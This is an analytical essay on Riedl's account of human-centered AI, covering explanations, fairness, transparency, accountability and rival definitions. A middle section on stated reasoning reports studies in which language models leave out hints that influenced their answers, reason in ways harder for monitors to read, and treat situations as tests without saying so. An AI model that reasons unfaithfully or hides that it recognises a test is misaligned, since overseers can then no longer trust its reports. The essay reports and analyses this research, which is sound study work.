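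The analogy also has a weakness that the essay does not discuss. When a person gives an inaccurate reason for an action, the listener can still often predict what that person will do next, because theory of mind works fairly well on other people, but Riedl says it works badly on machines. A machine that explains itself in human terms may encourage users to keep relying on their theory of mind, when the explanation was meant to help them revise it.

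Making explanations more faithful would not remove the risk, because a correct explanation can still mislead someone who doesn't understand it. MIT Technology Review described an experiment in which people used interpretability tools on a model trained on US census data. The tools sometimes helped them notice missing values, but participants tended to trust the visualizations too much and misread them. Some became more eager to deploy the model even though they could not say what the visualizations showed.

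Riedl anticipated some of these worries. He asks in the essay when it is appropriate to explain one black box by adding another, and suggests that rationales should be one of several techniques for different users. In their 2020 paper, Ehsan and Riedl question whether explanations should aim to win users' acceptance. They describe radiologists whose AI system sets the order in which they review cases. If the system ranks an emergency too low, an explanation that persuades the radiologist to accept the ranking does harm, while one that prompts reasonable doubt could prevent it. They suggest letting users voice disagreement, but leave open how to judge whether an explanation has produced the right amount of doubt.

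Ehsan and Riedl later used the term *explainability pitfalls* for unintended harmful effects of explanations. They had also noticed in the Frogger work that people familiar with computing seemed to react differently from others. To follow this up, they and their colleagues compared people with and without a background in AI in *The Who in XAI* (2024). Both groups placed unwarranted faith in numbers, though for different reasons. Technical training therefore did not protect people from overtrusting an explanation, which complicates the essay's sharp contrast between experts and non-experts.

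### Stated reasoning in language models

Language models have removed one limitation of the Frogger system, since users can object to a chatbot's answer or ask it to elaborate. But these models learn from human writing, so their explanations can be rationales in Riedl's sense. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a clear example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the rough size of the sum along one internal path and worked out its last digit along another. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

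Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This is more likely to be faithful than a rationale, because the model can use what it has written to reach the answer. But it can still omit something that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%.

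Written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. He also cited OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. More of the reasoning now happens where a reader cannot see it, though these results do not mean that the written reasoning is false.

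One response is to translate a model's internal activity into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this with two copies of a language model. The first receives an activation, the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one point, and describes it in text. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the text alone. The pair scores higher the closer the reconstruction comes to the original (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*).

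The Frogger network also turned a state into words, but its training rewarded text that sounded like a player's. In this method, the reconstruction fails unless the text carries information about the model's internal state. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without indicating this in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such findings with independent methods.

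They needed to, because the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness. A description can help the second model reconstruct the numbers even if it contains false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* notes that Anthropic itself found most of the individual claims in the descriptions implausible. Lindsey writes that the trend toward unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve and test methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their method to auditing, where researchers can check a surprising description by other means, which an ordinary user asking "Why did you do that?" usually cannot do.

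## Fairness, transparency and accountability, and how others have used the essay

Riedl's boldest claim is that many of the qualities people want from socially responsible systems "can be derived" from the two capacities. If he is right, engineers who build systems that understand people and explain themselves would also achieve much of the fairness, transparency and accountability people want. He argues for this in one paragraph of his conclusion.

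"Derived" could mean that a system with both capacities is fair, transparent and accountable because it has them, or only that the capacities make those qualities easier to achieve. The introduction doesn't make clear which Riedl means. He writes there that "much of our need" for socially beneficial AI stems from the capacities, but he presumably means from their absence. For example, people demand checks for prejudice because the software doesn't understand what prejudice is.

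### Fairness

Riedl defines fairness as requiring a system to treat all users equally and without prejudice. In 2019, developers pursued it by choosing data carefully and building in checks, but these measures cover only the cases developers anticipate. Riedl argues that a system able to reason about the norms of the population it serves can achieve the same effect in unanticipated cases.

This is attractive in lending, for example, where a developer might forbid software to use an applicant's ethnicity without knowing that, in one town, a street address reveals it. A system with a good model of local life could recognize that rejecting everyone from certain streets means rejecting an ethnic group.

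But the argument works only if the local norms oppose prejudice, a premise Riedl leaves out. Suppose lenders in this town have always turned the minority away, and most residents think that is proper. A system that learned and followed the town's norms would turn the minority away too. A more accurate model of those norms would make it discriminate more consistently, including in cases nobody had anticipated. Riedl notes that social and cultural biases come out in what people write, which is what he wants systems to learn from.

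Distinguishing what people do from what they approve of helps only a little, because in this town the majority approves. The minority presumably does not, so the population has no single set of norms to model, and someone has to decide whose norms count.

Even a society committed to equal treatment can disagree about what it requires. Ozmen Garibay, Winslow and colleagues (2023), in *Six Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Grand Challenges*, a joint statement by 26 specialists, report that "color-blind" loan underwriting systems recommend higher denial rates for minority applicants. This could happen if, for example, a bank lent to everyone who earned at least $40,000, and 80% of majority applicants but only 50% of minority applicants earned that much. The bank would apply the same rule to each person but reject 20% of majority applicants and 50% of minority applicants. To equalize the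 rates, it would need a different rule or a separate threshold for each group. Defenders of either policy could say that it treats people equally, and Riedl's definition gives no basis for choosing between them.

Riedl's best reply is that a system can model a norm without obeying it. It could record the town's prejudice as a fact about the town, compare it with a principle of fairness, and not act on it. He hints at this when he imagines systems that check their own conduct for fairness. Modeling local customs would still be useful, since a system that has no information about them will miss local forms of prejudice. But the principle of fairness has to come from a source other than those customs, such as the law or the designer, and someone has to rank it above custom. Understanding people may therefore be necessary for fairness in unforeseen cases, but it is not enough.

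### Transparency

Riedl defines transparency as giving end users some access to the datasets and workflows inside a working system. He then turns to explanations, which he expects to increase people's trust and make them more willing to keep using AI. But either access or explanation can exist without the other. An applicant rejected by a bank may learn nothing from published data, and the bank could send her a clear, correct letter about her income without letting anyone see its data.

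The difference matters when people want to detect discrimination. Suppose the bank in the invented example truthfully tells each rejected applicant that she earns less than $40,000. Each letter explains one decision well, but an applicant can't tell from it that the rule rejects half of one group and a fifth of the other. Someone must compare many decisions to find that out, which requires access to the records. Auditors and regulators are better placed to do this than the end users Riedl mentions.

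Riedl could answer that his second capacity covers more than explanation, since he also allows for "other means accessible to non-experts". A searchable summary of the bank's past decisions might qualify. Transparency would then follow from the capacity only because he had already included it there. The benefits he names are also a poor measure of transparency, because a customer who inspects a bank's records may have good reason to trust it less and borrow elsewhere.

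### Accountability

Riedl's claim about accountability is more modest than his claims about fairness and transparency. He calls remedy a critical aspect of accountability and writes that explanations "may even be the first step toward remedy".

Riedl describes remedy from the user's side but does not say who must provide it. Software cannot pay compensation or answer to a court. After a wrongly refused loan, the bank has to reopen the case, its supplier may have to repair the software, and a regulator may have to compel both to act. Ozmen Garibay and colleagues state that AI systems currently have no responsibilities, and that people are accountable for how the systems are designed and behave.

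If two banks run identical software and give identical explanations, but only one has an appeals office, a wrongly rejected applicant can get a remedy only at that bank. Accountability therefore cannot follow from the software's capacities alone.

Riedl words his claim cautiously enough to avoid some of these objections. He says it "seems" that "many" of the qualities can be derived, and he allows that other critical capacities may exist. If he means only that the capacities he describes contribute to these qualities, he is right, since knowledge of local customs helps to expose prejudice and an explanation helps an applicant decide whether to appeal. But on that reading, developers and institutions still need the checks, records and appeals procedures that advocates of socially responsible AI were already requesting. He is less cautious about transparency, writing that explanations "will"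 give people a greater sense of trust.

### How other researchers have cited the essay

Some later works cite the essay for the term "human-centered AI" without taking up its argument. Ozmen Garibay and colleagues cite it, along with two other works, for the aim of putting people back at the center of the AI lifecycle. They also write that AI lacks common sense and a concept of human values, which is close to Riedl's premise about machines that did not grow up in a society, but they cite other researchers for this.

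Truss and Schmitt (2024), in *Human-Centered AI Product Prototyping with No-Code AutoML*, propose a way for people who cannot program to prototype AI products. They cite the essay and eight other works for the statement that human-centered AI involves user orientation, ethics, safety, trustworthiness and responsibility. This is close to the usage Riedl wanted to broaden. Neither citing passage mentions the two capacities.

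*From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* includes Riedl's definition, but the central idea also appears in work that does not cite him. Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues (2021) conclude in *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence* that human-centered agents are "part of a larger system" that also includes people, society and the wider surroundings. Their wording is strikingly similar to Riedl's, but they may well have reached the idea independently.

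Pyae (2025), in *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, reviewed 81 definitions of human-centered AI and found no consensus. Pyae cites Ehsan and Riedl's 2020 paper on explanation but not Riedl's 2019 essay. In the same study, 120 AI professionals and other experts rated the importance of 26 attributes on a seven-point scale. "Human values", which Pyae defines as including fairness, transparency and privacy, came first with an average of 5.91. "User models", meaning computational representations of people's characteristics, preferences and behavior, came second to last with 4.93.

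User models are the attribute closest to Riedl's first capacity, although they mainly personalize a system and need not include social norms. The respondents thus cared less about user models than about the qualities Riedl hoped to derive from that capacity. This suggests that practitioners do not see modeling people as the foundation for those qualities, but it does not refute Riedl, because people can value a result without valuing the means to it.

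Riedl's own wording has also varied. His Georgia Tech profile, *Mark Riedl*, describes human-centered AI as developing technologies that "understand and interact with human users in more natural ways". It does not mention the larger system, and it lists explainable AI as a separate research topic.

### Rival definitions

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, puts human control first. In "Human-Centered AI", a 2021 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he recalls debating Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab in 1997. Maes wanted software agents that act unprompted, based on their users' interests, while Shneiderman wanted software that users understand and direct. Riedl is closer to Maes on this point, since he wants systems that anticipate what people need.

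Shneiderman gives the example of an older person clearing the dinner table. Conventional AI might lead to a robot that carries the dishes to the dishwasher. He would prefer a small dishwasher built into or beside the table, so that the person can load it without getting up. The robot could satisfy Riedl if it knew the household's customs and explained what it does, but Shneiderman would still object that it erodes the person's agency.

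Shneiderman's guidelines would require a loan-approval system to have bias tests, independent oversight and activity logs that work like an aircraft's flight recorder. Investigators could use the logs to find failures that no applicant had complained about. Like Riedl, he wants explanations that help people seek redress, but he thinks it is better to prevent the need for explanations with visual controls. For instance, an applicant could change the loan amount on a screen and see at once how that affected the decision.

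Wei Xu's overview, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, combines elements of both positions. Xu describes a design framework in which the AI system is both a tool and a possible collaborator. The system monitors and reasons about its user's state and surroundings, while the user keeps track of the system. This resembles Riedl's two capacities, but Xu adds that people must lead and keep final authority, so a loan officer at the bank could overrule the software. Riedl does not say who should prevail when a person and a system disagree. Xu acknowledges critics, including Shneiderman, who fear that treating AI as a teammate will weaken human control.

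Serafini and colleagues make human control part of a technical definition. People must always be able to intervene, so the agent's inputs must include a signal that a person wants it to stop. An inspector could check for this signal, whereas Riedl offers no such test. The agent must also obey the law, have goals that do not conflict with those of the people around it, and have models of people and their environment. It must give explanations that the recipient can understand and accept. These need not reflect how the agent reached its decision, so Riedl's rationales would be allowed.

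Other researchers look for human-centeredness in how developers work. Chancellor (2022), in *Towards Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, defines it as a set of practices that give human and social concerns the same weight as technical innovation. The first practice is to ask whether machine learning is the right approach, which can lead developers to build nothing. Chancellor had considered systems that would stop content moderators from seeing graphic posts about mental health. Developers who build such a system assume that the posts are the main problem, but moderators may also need better pay and safer working conditions.

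A bank that followed Chancellor would ask applicants what they need before building anything. It would also examine how it had framed the problem, because defining a good borrower as someone who has never missed a payment is already a judgment. Riedl starts with a system that someone has decided to build. Chancellor also counts the people whose data trained the system, whereas Riedl's list of stakeholders could leave out someone whose old credit record helped train the software but who has never dealt with the bank.

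In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2025) argues that AI is necessarily human-centered. Guest defines AI as any relationship in which a device appears to take over some human cognitive labor. This includes an alarm clock, which took over from the "knocker-uppers" who were paid to wake workers. Guest therefore asks whether a technology enhances people's abilities, replaces their labor without harm or displaces it harmfully. A calculator does little harm to an adult who knows arithmetic, but it can stop a child from learning to add. At the bank, loan officers might similarly lose the ability to judge an application themselves.

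Guest also objects to technology that hides human work. This criticism could also apply to rationales, which Guest does not discuss. Human players supplied the explanations behind the Frogger system, but viewers saw the results as the reasons of a single character on the screen. Guest adds that values such as transparency do not arise automatically and that people must keep upholding them. This conflicts with the strong reading of Riedl's derivation.

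Guest's classification is inconsistent. The calculator example implies that a technology's effect depends on who uses it and how. Yet Guest labels large language models, image generators and chatbots as harmful displacement when compared with essay writing, art and companionship, without allowing for different users.

These authors offer alternatives to Riedl's approach rather than responding to it. Shneiderman, Serafini and colleagues, Chancellor and Guest do not cite his essay. Xu lists it as a reference but bases the framework on other work, including a theory of how people stay aware of a changing situation. The table applies each approach to the loan-approval system.

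| Approach | What it asks for that Riedl does not | What Riedl asks for that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Shneiderman | Activity logs, bias tests and independent oversight | Software that models applicants' social norms |
| Xu's framework | A loan officer with final authority | Attention to applicants' norms as well as the officer's state and surroundings |
| Serafini and colleagues | A way to interrupt the software, and compliance with the law | Knowledge of unwritten norms |
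| Chancellor | A decision about whether to use machine learning at all | Particular abilities in the finished software |
| Guest | Attention to officers' skills and to hidden labor | Software that models people and explains itself |

Riedl's distinctive demand is about how the software treats an applicant whose situation nobody planned for. Suppose she comes from a community where relatives pool their savings to help one another buy homes. Software without information about this custom might treat a large transfer from her cousin as a hidden debt. A loan officer with final authority could correct the mistake, but only if the officer knew about the custom. Chancellor's consultations could reveal the custom before anyone built the system, provided that the developers spoke to the right community. Riedl hopes the software would already have information about the custom.
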